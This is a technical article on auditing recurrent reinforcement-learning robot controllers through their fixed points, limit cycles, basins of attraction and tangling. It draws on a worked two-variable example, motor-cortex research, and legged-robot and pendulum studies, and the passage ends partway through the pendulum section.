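# Auditing reinforcement learning control policies through their attractors and limit cycles

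## Fixed points, limit cycles and basins in a controlled machine

Reinforcement learning builds a decision rule by trial and error. A program tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the rule to raise the total score. In robotics the rule is usually a neural network that reads the sensors many times a second and sends commands to the motors. Engineers call the network the "policy" and the machine it controls the "plant". *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo et al., 2024) surveyed policies that had moved beyond simulation. It found them in commercial four-legged robots and champion-level drone racing, but in urban driving the method had not advanced past simulators and confined field tests. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala et al., 2026) describes policies trained entirely in simulation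 as a widely used way to make legged robots walk and get up after a fall.

These networks are small, under 10 million parameters by Frey and colleagues' account. Some are feedforward: the current observation goes in and an action comes out. A recurrent policy also has a hidden state, a vector of internal activations that it updates at every step and carries forward as memory. In symbols,

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)),  a(t) = π(h(t), o(t)),

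where o is the observation, h the hidden state and a the action. Memory helps because sensors leave things out. A robot that walks without cameras has no direct reading of the terrain, for instance, but the recent history of its joints carries traces of it.

A reward total measures how the policy performed only on the runs that somebody tried. Whoever approves the machine needs to know which behaviours it can settle into and which starting states lead to each one. Good field performance does not answer this. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) describes a method that searches for sequences of disturbances that make a walking robot fail in simulation. One of the two policies in its case studies is a recurrent policy that had been used in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence agency's contest for underground robots. Such a search finds failures one at a time and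 does not show how many other bad starting states lie nearby. Formal guarantees would settle the question, but Frey and colleagues call the verification of legged-robot policies an open problem, with a substantial gap between what the robots can do and what anyone can prove about them.

A possible way in comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which has a vocabulary for exactly this sort of question.

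### The vocabulary of long-run behaviour

A discrete-time dynamical system consists of a state s and a rule F that gives the next state, s(t+1) = F(s(t)). A fixed point is a state s* that the rule maps to itself, F(s*) = s*. For example, a robot that stands still is at a fixed point.

Whether the system returns to a fixed point after a small push depends on the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of F at s*. A small deviation d obeys d(t+1) ≈ J d(t), so along each eigenvector of J the deviation multiplies by the corresponding eigenvalue at every step. If all the eigenvalues have modulus below 1, every small deviation dies out and the fixed point attracts. If even one has modulus above 1, some deviations grow. A complex pair with modulus r and angle θ makes the deviation spiral, scaling by r and turning through θ at each step, so that a full turn takes 360/θ steps with θ in degrees.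 (When the largest modulus is exactly 1, the test gives no verdict, and the answer depends on the curvature of F.)

A saddle point has some eigenvalues with magnitude below 1 and others with magnitude above 1, so it attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along at least one. Saddles matter to an auditor because the states that converge to one often form the border between two outcomes.

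A limit cycle is an isolated closed orbit, and a stable one draws nearby trajectories back. Steady walking is the standard example. A test of stability should measure the distance to the nearest point of the orbit and ignore timing, so that a robot that stumbles and rejoins its gait half a step late still counts as having recovered. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) notes that linear systems cannot produce stable limit cycles. Scaling a periodic solution of a linear system by any constant gives another solution, so its orbit is never isolated.

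A fixed point or limit cycle that draws in all nearby trajectories is an attractor. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states whose trajectories end there. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) defines a trajectory as ending at an attractor if, for every neighbourhood of the attractor, however small, the trajectory stays inside it from some step onward. For a complicated robot, methods estimate or prove only part of the basin, called a region of attraction, and that part can be small. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods on one pendulum under a standard linear controller. One method based on a simplified analytical model recovered 70% of the true region's volume, and another recovered 3%.

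A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate (positive) or converge (negative). *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite-time version, computed by running the system twice from almost the same state and averaging the logarithm of the factor by which the gap changes per step. Nearby trajectories also converge around an attracting fixed point, so a negative value alone cannot identify a cycle. On a freely running cycle, a nudge forward along the orbit persists as a shift in timing, and the largest exponent is zero.

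A Lyapunov function V works like energy in a system with friction. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in some region, and smaller after every step. If no trajectory leaves that region, every trajectory in it converges to the target, so no one has to simulate them all, but finding such a function for a neural policy is hard.

### The policy alone, the closed loop and the step-to-step map

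All these terms presuppose a choice of system, and for a recurrent policy an auditor has more than one to choose from.

The easiest system to analyze is the policy in isolation, because this requires the network's weights but no simulator. The analyst disconnects the plant, holds the observation o constant, and iterates the memory update h(t+1) = f(h(t), o). Numerical search can then list the fixed points. For example, *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023) reports seven fixed points for one recurrent policy of a simulated quadruped.

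The closed loop is the plant and the policy together, each feeding the other. Whether a robot will fall depends on both, so any claim about falling is about the closed loop. The state of the loop is the pair (plant state, hidden state). At each step, the policy computes an action from the observation and the hidden state, and the action then moves the plant. Li and colleagues explicitly choose this joint state rather than the policy alone. Ger and Barak (2025) make the same choice in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, where they stack both parts into one vector and follow the eigenvalues of the combined matrix.

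A third object, the step-to-step map or Poincaré map, is often more convenient for periodic motion. It relates the closed loop's state at one recurring event, such as the landing of a particular foot, to its state the next time that event occurs. A gait that traces a closed orbit through hundreds of control steps becomes a single fixed point of this map, so the eigenvalue test applies again. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states the criterion for a four-legged robot: the gait is orbitally stable if and only if every eigenvalue of the linearised map has magnitude below one. *HALO* (Werner, Esteban and colleagues, 2026) uses the map from footstrike to footstrike to study machines under reinforcement-learning policies, including a humanoid. A robot that falls has no next footstrike, so the map can show that a gait repels nearby states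 but not where those states end up. If the policy is recurrent, the state at footstrike has to include the hidden state, because otherwise two landings that look identical can have different successors.

The step-to-step map is derived from the closed loop, so analyzing either one must give the same result for a gait. But analyzing the policy alone can be very misleading, as an example small enough to solve by hand shows.

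### A machine with two variables

Let the plant be a single number x, the distance from where it ought to be, and let the policy's memory be a single number h:

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) − k tanh(h(t))

h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + x(t)

Without control, the plant's state x moves 10% further from zero at each step. The memory h keeps half of its old value and adds the latest reading of x. The command to the motor is −k tanh(h), where tanh is an S-shaped function that follows h near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. The size of the command therefore cannot exceed the strength k, just as a real motor has a maximum torque.

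When the policy is isolated and x is fixed at zero, its memory obeys h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t), which has one fixed point, at h = 0, with eigenvalue 0.5. Fixing x at another constant c moves the fixed point to h = 2c and leaves the eigenvalue unchanged. The strength k has no effect here because it appears in the policy's output, which the isolated memory lacks. An auditor who examined only this part would therefore report a stable network with a single attractor, whatever the value of k.

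Now connect the plant. At the origin tanh(h) has slope 1, and the Jacobian of the closed loop has rows (1.1, −k) and (1, 0.5). Its eigenvalues solve

λ² − 1.6λ + (0.55 + k) = 0.

Both roots have modulus below 1 exactly when 0.05 < k < 0.45. Below 0.05 the control is too weak. When x moves slowly, the memory settles at about 2x, so the command is about 2kx, which is less than the drift of 0.1x. Above 0.45 the control is too strong given its delay. The memory lags behind the plant, so the command keeps pushing in the same direction after x has crossed zero, and at this strength each swing is larger than the last.

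| k | Eigenvalue of the memory alone | Eigenvalues of the closed loop at the origin | Fixed points of the closed loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 1.04 and 0.56 | origin only, a saddle |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.80 ± 0.46i (modulus 0.92) | attracting origin; saddles near x = ±3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 ± 0.64i (modulus 1.02) | repelling origin; saddles near x = ±5 |

At k = 0.3, the healthy setting, small disturbances spiral into the origin, shrinking by about 8% per step, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of ln 0.92, or about −0.08. There are also two other fixed points. Any fixed point must satisfy h = 2x from the memory equation and 0.1x = 0.3 tanh(2x) from the plant equation, and the nonzero solutions are very near x = 3 and x = −3, with h near 6 and −6. Tanh is nearly flat there, so small changes in the memory barely alter the command. This effectively breaks the feedback loop,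 leaving eigenvalues almost exactly equal to those of the plant and memory on their own, 1.1 and 0.5. Both points are saddles because one eigenvalue is above 1 and the other is below.

The basin of the healthy state lies entirely between x = −3 and x = 3. The command can pull x back by at most 0.3 per step, and once x exceeds 3 the drift of 0.1x is larger than that, so x grows forever whatever the memory holds. The basin does not fill this strip, because recovery also depends on the memory h. From x = 2.5 with h = 6, the machine recovers. From x = 2.5 with h = −6, the stale memory makes the command push x outward, the next value is x = 3.05, and the machine cannot recover. With an empty memory, h = 0, a start at x = 2.7 returns and a start at x = 2.75 does not. A tester who resets the hidden state to zero before every trial therefore explores only one line through the basin, while a shove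 in the middle of a run happens when h has some other value.

In the same setting, one proof of convergence covers only part of the true basin. The function V = x² − 0.6xh + 0.3h² shrinks by exactly 15% per step in the linearised loop. With the real tanh, V still provably decreases at every step if it starts below 0.53. Along the line h = 0, this certifies starting points out to about x = 0.73, roughly a quarter of the distance from which the machine recovers. Starting points in the rest of the basin are not unsafe merely because this proof does not cover them, and a different V might certify more of them.

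At k = 0.5 the origin repels. The modulus is about 1.02, so a small disturbance grows by about 2% per step, or a factor of 3.4 over 50 steps. A short test with a small push could easily miss this growth. It eventually stops because tanh saturates. As h swings more widely, the command falls further short of k times h, and the control becomes effectively weaker.

Engineers estimate the outcome with a describing function, which replaces the curve with the straight-line gain that best matches its response to a sine wave of a given size. This approximation neglects the wave's overtones. The swing stays the same size when the eigenvalues have modulus 1, which requires an effective strength of 0.45, or 90% of 0.5. For tanh, the gain drops to 90% when h swings by about 0.68 either side of zero, and x then swings by about 0.46. At that strength the eigenvalues are 0.8 ± 0.6i, an angle of 36.9 degrees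 per step, so the estimated period is 9.8 steps. Iterating the original equations for ten steps from x = 0.20 and h = 0.68 gives x = 0.14 and h = 0.67, slightly past one full turn, which is consistent with the estimate.

In this transition, a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the unit circle and a closed curve appears around the fixed point. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hopf bifurcation* calls it a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the discrete-time relative of the Hopf bifurcation. *Bifurcations of Maps* (2019) adds that the curve is stable in the supercritical case. The example is supercritical because larger swings weaken the control and so damp themselves. The state hops around the curve and need not land on the same points again, because 9.8 is not a whole number, but an audit can treat the curve as a stable limit cycle.

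It is also unwanted. The machine neither holds its position nor fails outright, and it would pass a test that checked only whether x stayed between −1 and 1.

Runaway is also possible at k = 0.5, beyond the saddles near x = ±5. Raising k moves the runaway region further out but never removes it. *Global stabilization of linear systems with bounds on the feedback* (2016) gives the general condition for a linear plant with a bounded input: some controller can bring it back from every state if and only if the plant is stabilisable without the bound and has no exponentially growing mode. Here the factor 1.1 makes the uncontrolled state grow exponentially, so no policy with the same motor can bring it back from every state. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) proves a scalar version in continuous time. A real machine that runs away hits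 a joint stop or the floor and stays there, and that resting state is then an attractor with its own basin. Vieira and colleagues sort the attractors of a simulated humanoid into desired and undesired.

These two equations can produce a healthy state, an unwanted oscillation and a runaway, but not all at the same value of k. At k = 0.3 the machine either recovers or runs away, and at k = 0.5 it either oscillates or runs away. According to the describing-function estimate, the oscillation cannot be sustained when k is below 0.45, because bending only lowers the effective strength.

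### Why a stable memory settles so little

The example illustrates a general problem. Near a fixed point, any recurrent policy and its plant have a joint Jacobian made of four blocks: the plant's effect on itself, the policy's effect on the plant, the plant's effect on the policy, and the memory's effect on itself. Control theorists have long used this matrix. Gümüşsoy and Özbay (2020), in *Remarks on Strong Stabilization and Stable H-infinity Controller Design*, give it for linear controllers and equate the stability of the loop with the stability of the whole matrix. Analysing the policy in isolation means examining only the memory block. The eigenvalues of that block are guaranteed to be eigenvalues of the whole matrix only if one of the two coupling blocks is zero, in which case the policy either doesn't respond to the plant or doesn't affect it, and so isn't doing feedback control.

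Ordinary training can produce this mismatch. Ger and Barak trained a recurrent network of 100 units to bring a sliding mass to rest at a target, giving it the mass's position but not its velocity. Early in training, the network learns to push the mass toward the target based on its current position. The recurrent weights matter so little at this stage that the analysis sets them to zero, which makes the memory as stable as possible in isolation. But the closed loop has a complex pair of eigenvalues with modulus above 1, so the mass swings ever more widely. The closed loop becomes stable only later in training, once the hidden state represents velocity.

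They attribute the persistence of the unstable stage to the short training episodes. Over 50 steps, the gain from quickly correcting the position competes with the cost of slow growth. Shortening the episodes moved the dominant eigenvalue away from the stable range, and lengthening them moved it back. This matters for auditing because a policy can score respectably over a training episode even if its loop diverges when run for longer. The mathematics assumes linear networks, although simulations with tanh units went through the same stages.

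The opposite error is also possible. If we swap the two numbers in the worked example, the plant decays by itself with factor 0.5 and the memory grows by itself with factor 1.1. The isolated memory is now unstable, but the closed loop has the same characteristic equation as before, so its origin is still stable for k between 0.05 and 0.45. The memory stays bounded near the origin because feedback from the plant keeps correcting it.

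In the swapped machine an unstable memory is harmless and a designer could replace it, but for some plants no stable replacement exists. Gümüşsoy and Özbay recall the parity interlacing property, the condition under which a stable linear controller can stabilise a linear plant. A plant's poles are the growth rates of its own modes, and its zeros are the rates at which an input can grow without showing up in the output. The condition requires an even number of poles between any two zeros on the positive real axis, counting infinity as a point on it. A plant with zeros at 1 and infinity and a single unstable pole at 2 fails the test. *Robust Instability Radius for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2026) restates the condition for systems with many inputs and outputs and also concludes that no stable element can stabilise the loop when the condition fails. A smooth neural policy behaves like a linear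 controller close to a fixed point, so the condition applies there too. For a plant that fails it, an auditor who rejected every policy with an unstable memory would reject every policy whose linearisation can stabilise the plant.

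## Motor cortex and the methods for reading recurrent networks

Neuroscientists were trying to understand a controller from its internal activity long before anyone trained a walking robot by reinforcement learning. The motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs voluntary movement, is a recurrent network in a loop with the spinal cord, the muscles and the senses. Most early theories treated each of its neurons as a gauge for some feature of the movement, such as the direction or speed of the hand. The rival view treats the whole population as a dynamical system:

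dr/dt = f(r(t)) + u(t),

where r lists the firing rates of all the neurons, f describes how they drive one another, and u is input from elsewhere. For a recurrent policy, r corresponds to the hidden state and u to the effect of the observation. A short history by the Simons Foundation (2020) traces the idea back to at least 1992, but it was hard to test until researchers could record from many neurons.

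### Rotations during reaching

For *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues trained four monkeys to reach for targets on a screen. Two also had to curve their reaches around barriers. A delay between the target's appearance and the signal to move gave the monkeys time to prepare. The nine data sets contained 469 individually recorded neurons and another 364 recordings from implanted electrode arrays, and each data set covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach.

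Taken one at a time, the neurons looked disorderly, with firing rates that rose and fell several times during a reach. To look for order in the population, the team averaged each neuron's activity over repeated reaches, kept the six strongest patterns (by principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them) and fitted

dx/dt = M x, with M = −Mᵀ.

A matrix with this symmetry has purely imaginary eigenvalues, so it can rotate the state but cannot stretch or shrink it. The method, called jPCA, uses the eigenvalues of largest magnitude to find the plane with the strongest rotation.

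jPCA fits a rotation to any data it receives, so the quality of the fit matters. Over 200 milliseconds of movement, a single plane captured 28% of the variance on average, and two or three planes with different rotation frequencies together captured 50–70%. The neural state rotated in the same direction for every reach, even for reaches in opposite directions, and preparatory activity set its starting phase. A matrix restricted to rotations fitted the data nearly as well as the best unconstrained matrix. Neither recorded muscle activity nor simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity showed consistent rotations.

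Although a reach isn't rhythmic, Churchland and colleagues suggest that rotations are building blocks for the muscle commands that produce it. They reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle as the sum of two brief oscillations, at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second in one data set, by changing only the amplitudes and phases from reach to reach. The fits correlated with the recordings at 0.97 to 0.99. On this account, a faster reach needs a larger rotation, not a quicker one. In the two monkeys that made both fast and slow reaches, the rotation was larger and slightly slower for fast reaches (8.8 against 9.8 radians per second in one animal, 12.2 against 13.5 in the other). This is probably the most informative result in the paper, because activity that merely tracked the hand should have sped up with it.

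### Where a rotation can come from

But rotations are easy to produce. If one signal is a quarter of a cycle behind another, plotting the two against each other gives a circle, whatever generated them. Lebedev and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the 2012 recordings and ran simple simulations in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*. Rotations appeared whenever the neurons reached their peak rates in the same order across conditions, and an almost arbitrary simulation with such an order reproduced them. Researchers now also commonly look for rotations outside the motor system. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* lists applications of jPCA to visual and auditory cortex.

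Sensory feedback is the more serious alternative for anyone studying controllers. Kalidindi and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained recurrent networks to control a simulated arm using feedback from the limb. The networks' activity still rotated when the team removed the recurrent connections. The team also analysed recordings from seven monkeys that corrected for a sudden load on the arm. During the correction, activity rotated in both motor cortex and somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and limb position.

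The two-variable machine from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose it has a second memory unit that stores the latest reading of x and does nothing else. In isolation, the memory has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, which are both real, so it cannot rotate. But in the closed loop at k = 0.3, the plant's state oscillates as it settles, and the two memory units follow it with different lags. Plotted against each other, they spiral inwards at about 30 degrees per step. A linear model fitted to the two units alone would fit perfectly after the first step and return the eigenvalues of the loop, 0.80 ± 0.46i. One could not tell from the recording that the rotation disappears when the plant is disconnected.

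The defenders' best reply, made by Churchland and colleagues, is that feedback from the limb cannot explain roughly the first 150 milliseconds of the rotation, because the hand has not moved yet. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control*, which itself presents a feedback model, notes that an earlier model reproduced the oscillation without any sensory feedback. So a network's activity can rotate with or without feedback. The timing argument does not rule out input from other brain areas, and the 2012 paper does not settle whether the responsible circuit is local to the cortex or also runs through the spinal cord and deeper structures. A rotation in a policy's hidden state is therefore evidence about the closed loop, and attributing it to the network itself requires a further experiment.

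### Tangling

A more discriminating measure looks for places where a trajectory contradicts itself. Russo and colleagues introduced it in *Motor Cortex Embeds Muscle-like Commands in an Untangled Population Response* (2018) and called it tangling:

Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)‖² / (‖x(t) − x(t′)‖² + ε).

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Q is large when the state at another time t′ is almost the same but is changing very differently.

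A system that runs entirely on its own dynamics obeys ẋ = f(x), so each state has only one velocity and the trajectory can never cross itself, though it can come close. If f is smooth and L is the steepest rate at which it changes with x, the velocities at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them, so the tangling Q cannot exceed L². High tangling therefore requires a steep f, which lets a little noise in the state send the system in the wrong direction. An input-driven system has no such constraint, because the input can determine its direction at a crossing.

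With β = 0, the curve (sin t, sin 2t, β cos t) is a flat figure-eight that passes through the origin twice per cycle with different velocities. Setting ε to a tenth of the total variance, as is common, gives Q = 4/0.1 = 40 at the crossing. With β = 1, the third coordinate separates the two passes, and the ratio for this pair of points drops to just under 1. Q there is still about 9, because a different pair now gives the maximum. On a circle traversed at one radian per unit of time, Q stays below 1 everywhere.

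Russo and colleagues had monkeys turn a hand pedal forwards and backwards. Muscle activity was often highly tangled, because similar levels of activation occur in both directions, but activity in motor cortex was much less tangled. According to *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, the cortical loops for forward and backward cycling seem to overlap in the two dominant dimensions, but a third dimension keeps them well apart wherever they appear to cross, which keeps tangling low. Russo and colleagues also trained artificial networks to follow prescribed trajectories and found that networks with less tangled trajectories tolerated more noise.

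Low tangling does not show which brain area generates a movement. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* found low tangling in both hemispheres while a monkey cycled with one arm, although only one hemisphere drives that arm. In *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*, Saxena, Russo and colleagues (2022) take low tangling as support for the view that motor cortex relies partly on internal recurrence, with some qualifications. When a target appears, for instance, high tangling is desirable because the new input should override the current state. They also argue that low tangling benefits the dynamical system as a whole, but that any one part may not need it. Somatosensory cortex, for example, is highly tangled but is still part of the loop that produces the movement.

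A tangled hidden state therefore does not prove that a policy is fragile, because the plant's state may distinguish two moments with similar hidden states.

### Pushing on the cortex

Recordings of normal movement provide little information about how a circuit recovers from a disturbance. In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) directly disturbed activity in the motor cortex of four monkeys during reaching movements and compared three hypotheses. If the cortex is a reservoir with rich dynamics in many dimensions, almost any disturbance should have complicated, lasting effects. If outside inputs drive the activity along a fixed path, every disturbance should fade quickly. If the dynamics that matter occupy only a few dimensions, the effect of a disturbance should depend on its direction.

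In two of the monkeys, the team made excitatory neurons sensitive to light and delivered 200-millisecond light pulses. The pulses displaced the population state by more than the greatest distance between any two states in normal reaching. The displacement decayed rapidly once the light went off, and the path and speed of the reach did not change, although pulses to premotor cortex at the signal to move delayed the reach slightly. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that motor cortex acts as a reservoir.

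The obvious model of the data, a linear one fitted to undisturbed trials, wrongly predicted a slow recovery. Much of the displacement lay along directions in which normal activity varies a lot, and the model had learned slow dynamics along those directions.

O'Shea and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a model of 1,500 to 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory units. They confined its slow dynamics to a randomly chosen subspace with one hundredth as many dimensions as there are units. A push in a random direction has an expected tenth of its length (√(1/100)) in that subspace, and the part outside it dies out. Excitation and inhibition also briefly amplify many inputs along one shared direction, so activity along that direction has high variance even though it has almost no lasting influence.

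The other two monkeys received electrical pulses, which shifted the state and, in many sessions, also squeezed the states for different reaches towards a common point. In some sessions, mostly with stimulation of primary motor cortex, the hand visibly veered off course. Across 12 primary motor cortex sessions, the amount of squeezing accounted for 63% of the variance in how much the hand's velocity changed, while the size of the overall displacement did not predict this change. The squeezing lasted for hundreds of milliseconds, which counts against the fixed-path hypothesis. In most data sets, the excitatory-inhibitory model predicted the recovery over the next 200 milliseconds, although the team had fitted it only to trials without stimulation.

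An audit that plots the two or three directions of greatest variance in a policy's hidden state could fail in the same way as the linear model, because those directions may not be the ones that govern recovery. A random push to the hidden state, even a large one, may also barely test recovery.

### Searching a network for its fixed points

No one has the equations of a monkey's cortex, but the equations of an artificial network are available exactly. David Sussillo and Omri Barak took advantage of this in *Opening the Black Box* (2013), which set out the standard way to find a recurrent network's fixed points:

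1. Hold the input o constant, so that the memory update becomes a fixed rule F(h) = f(h, o).
2. Collect many starting states, usually hidden states that the network visits during its task, often with some noise added.
3. From each one, use an optimiser to minimise q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖². This is half the squared distance that the state would move in one step, so it is zero exactly at the fixed points.
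4. Discard the results whose q is still above a chosen tolerance, and cluster the rest so that near-duplicates count as one point.
5. Compute the Jacobian of F at each remaining point and apply the eigenvalue test from the previous section to tell attractors from saddles.

Minimising q finds both attractors and saddles, whereas running the network finds the attractors but almost always misses the saddles, because trajectories leave them. Saddles matter because they often explain how a network switches between behaviours. In one of Sussillo and Barak's examples, a network trained to remember three binary values has an attractor for each of the eight combinations, and saddles between them direct the state from one memory to another when an input arrives.

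The optimiser can also stop where q is small but not zero. The gradient of q is (J − I)ᵀ(F(h) − h), where I is the identity matrix. It vanishes at every fixed point, but it can also vanish where the state is still moving, provided J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 there. If such a point is a local minimum with a tiny q, it is a slow point, where the state may linger for a long time before leaving.

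A single unit with the update h(t+1) = tanh(1.5 h(t) + o) shows both slow points and the effect of the input o. At o = 0, it has attractors near h = 0.86 and h = −0.86 and a repelling fixed point at h = 0. As o rises, the lower attractor and the repelling point approach each other, and they merge and disappear at about o = 0.2075. At o = 0.3, the only fixed point is an attractor near h = 0.94. An analyst would therefore report that the network can store one of two values if they held the input at 0, but that it always ends up in the same state if they held it at 0.3.

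Just past the merger, at o = 0.208, the lower attractor no longer exists, but the optimiser still finds a minimum near h = −0.58 with q of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. A search with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would list this minimum as a fixed point. A state that starts below it needs nearly 200 steps to pass it, which is almost four seconds for a controller that runs 50 times a second. This slow point can be treated as an attractor for a reach that lasts half a second, but not for a robot that has to stand for an hour.

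The input is hard to choose for a walking robot because the robot's observations change at every step. Analysts can freeze the input at its average, at zero or at a snapshot from a run, but each choice gives a different set of fixed points, and the real hidden state may never settle near any of them. This caveat applies to the seven fixed points reported for the quadruped policy in the previous section and to those of an agent that balances a pendulum. The search also misses limit cycles, because the state keeps moving around a cycle and q never reaches zero there. To find a gait this way, analysts would have to apply the search to the step-to-step map of the closed loop. Like any search from a finite set of starting states, it is not guaranteed to find everything.

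### A walking robot and an arm with artificial muscles

Researchers have since applied these measures to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *Dynamical Motor Control Learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* found that one such controller's activity rotated at the same frequency for every target, while the phase and amplitude depended on the target, much as in the monkeys. *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* (Rush, Jayaram and Humbert, 2023) measured tangling in a walking policy for a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The policy's memory was a layer of 128 long short-term memory cells, a common type of recurrent unit. The policy received 176 observations, including joint angles and terrain depth, and sent torque commands to 12 joints.

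They compared the memory with motor cortex and the torque commands with muscles. In forward walking at 2 metres per second, the memory traced a smooth, nearly circular loop, while the torques traced a more tangled figure-eight. The contrast held when they compared walking forwards with backwards, left with right, and turning one way with the other, using 100 simulated robots for each condition. It also held across seven speeds from 0.8 to 2 metres per second. The memory's loops for these speeds were separate from one another.

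The comparison used published findings on monkeys, not new recordings, and the match was incomplete. When monkeys reverse the pedal, their muscle activity rotates in the opposite direction, but their cortical activity keeps rotating in the same direction. In the robot, both the torques and the memory reversed direction. Tangling in the memory still stayed low because its two loops lay in different parts of the state space. Adding the robot's last torque commands to its observations raised the tangling, so the measure also depends on which inputs the designer gives the network.

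Rush and colleagues also gave the robot a virtual push by changing its body velocity for one time step. The memory returned to its usual loop within one or two gait cycles, which they took to confirm a stable limit cycle. This evidence is weaker than they suggest. They pushed one robot once, which leaves the edge of the basin unknown. The test also doesn't show whether the memory helped the robot recover, because the memory and body were connected in a closed loop. Any stable memory that followed the robot's periodic sensor readings would return to its loop once the legs had recovered.

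In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) made the comparison using a physical robot. They built a flexible arm with artificial muscles that contract when an electric current heats them. They trained a 512-unit recurrent policy in simulation and transferred it to the arm, where its average reaching error stayed below 5 millimetres even with up to three muscles disabled.

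The population activity rotated during reaches, far more strongly than surrogate data with the same covariances. This comparison is a standard check against the objection that smooth, tuned signals rotate by default. The team then varied the number of independent control channels. Three channels match the three dimensions in which the tip can move, so 6 or 12 give the controller several ways to make the same movement. As the number of channels increased from 3 to 6 to 12, the rotations became more consistent and the reaches more accurate. Stable rotations and accurate reaching both emerged at around the 2,000th training episode.

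Chen and colleagues conclude that the rotations steer the arm, pushing it sideways to correct its course. The correlation with accuracy cannot establish this, since it comes from only three configurations, and extra channels make the arm easier to control, which could improve the accuracy and the rotations independently. Two other experiments test the claim more directly. A feedforward network trained on the same task rotated much more weakly and reached less accurately, which suggests that memory contributes to the rotations. Cutting the connections of the units most involved in the rotation also increased the reaching error more than cutting those of random units. This kind of intervention is needed to resolve the debate, but the selected units may simply have been more active than the random ones, in which case disconnecting them would do more damage whatever their role.

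Feedback could also explain the rotations. The team argues that sensory delays and noise are not responsible, because the rotations looked alike in simulation and on the physical arm. But every controller received sensory feedback in both settings, so the comparison cannot separate the network's own dynamics from those of the feedback loop. The team's linear analysis has the same problem. They fitted a matrix to successive hidden states and explained 90% or more of the variance, but with the arm attached, the matrix captures the arm's response as well as the network's, as the fit to the two memory units did in the worked example. One could separate the two by computing the Jacobian of the memory update directly from the trained weights, or by replaying a recorded stream of observations to the network and nudging its hidden state. If the effect of the nudge died out at once under the replayed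 input but lingered with the arm attached, the arm would be sustaining it.

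## A recurrent agent that balances a pendulum

The physics of a pendulum fits in two lines, so one can check conclusions drawn from a network's fixed points against the pendulum's actual motion. Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, trained recurrent policies to balance the simulated pendulum in OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems, and tracked the policies' hidden states through training. The paper is only two pages long. They also gave a workshop talk on the work, but Singh's *Research* page lists no journal version, and their later papers compare networks with one another instead.

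Each policy had 64 recurrent units with the update

h(t) = tanh(W_h h(t−1) + W_x x(t) + b),

where x is the observation, W_h and W_x are weight matrices and b is a constant. One further layer turned the hidden state into a torque. The team trained the policies by policy gradients, a method that adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Training lasted 100 updates of 1,024 steps each, or about 85 minutes of simulated time at Gym's standard 20 steps per second. Some agents observed the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and others only the angle.

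### Why the angle alone is not enough

Close to the upright position, one step of Gym's standard pendulum is approximately

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.75 θ(t) + 0.15 u(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.05 ω(t+1),

where θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω is the angular velocity and u is the torque. Without torque, the eigenvalues are 1.21 and 0.82, so the upright position is a saddle and the pendulum topples.

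Suppose a policy without memory pushes back in proportion to the angle, u = −Kθ. The product of the two eigenvalues is then 1 for every K, so they can't both have modulus below 1. At best, the pendulum oscillates about the upright position forever.

Remembering the previous reading solves the problem, because the policy can then calculate velocity from θ(t) − θ(t−1) = 0.05 ω(t) and apply u = −Kθ − Dω. With K = 10 and D = 2, the eigenvalues have modulus 0.84, so the pendulum settles. Ger and Barak studied a sliding mass that posed the same problem, since their network also had to infer velocity from position.

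The motor is also weak. At Gym's standard torque limit, it can hold the pendulum still only within about 24 degrees of upright or of hanging straight down. From most other angles, the policy has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up speed.

### A ring with two fixed points

As training progressed, both kinds of agent developed a sharper boundary between states where they pushed one way and states where they pushed the other. The boundary was sharper for agents that observed velocity.

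In the angle-only agents, the hidden state contracted into a ring, and position around the ring represented the pendulum's angle. A stable fixed point appeared early in training and gradually moved towards the position for upright. An unstable fixed point appeared later and settled at the position for hanging straight down.

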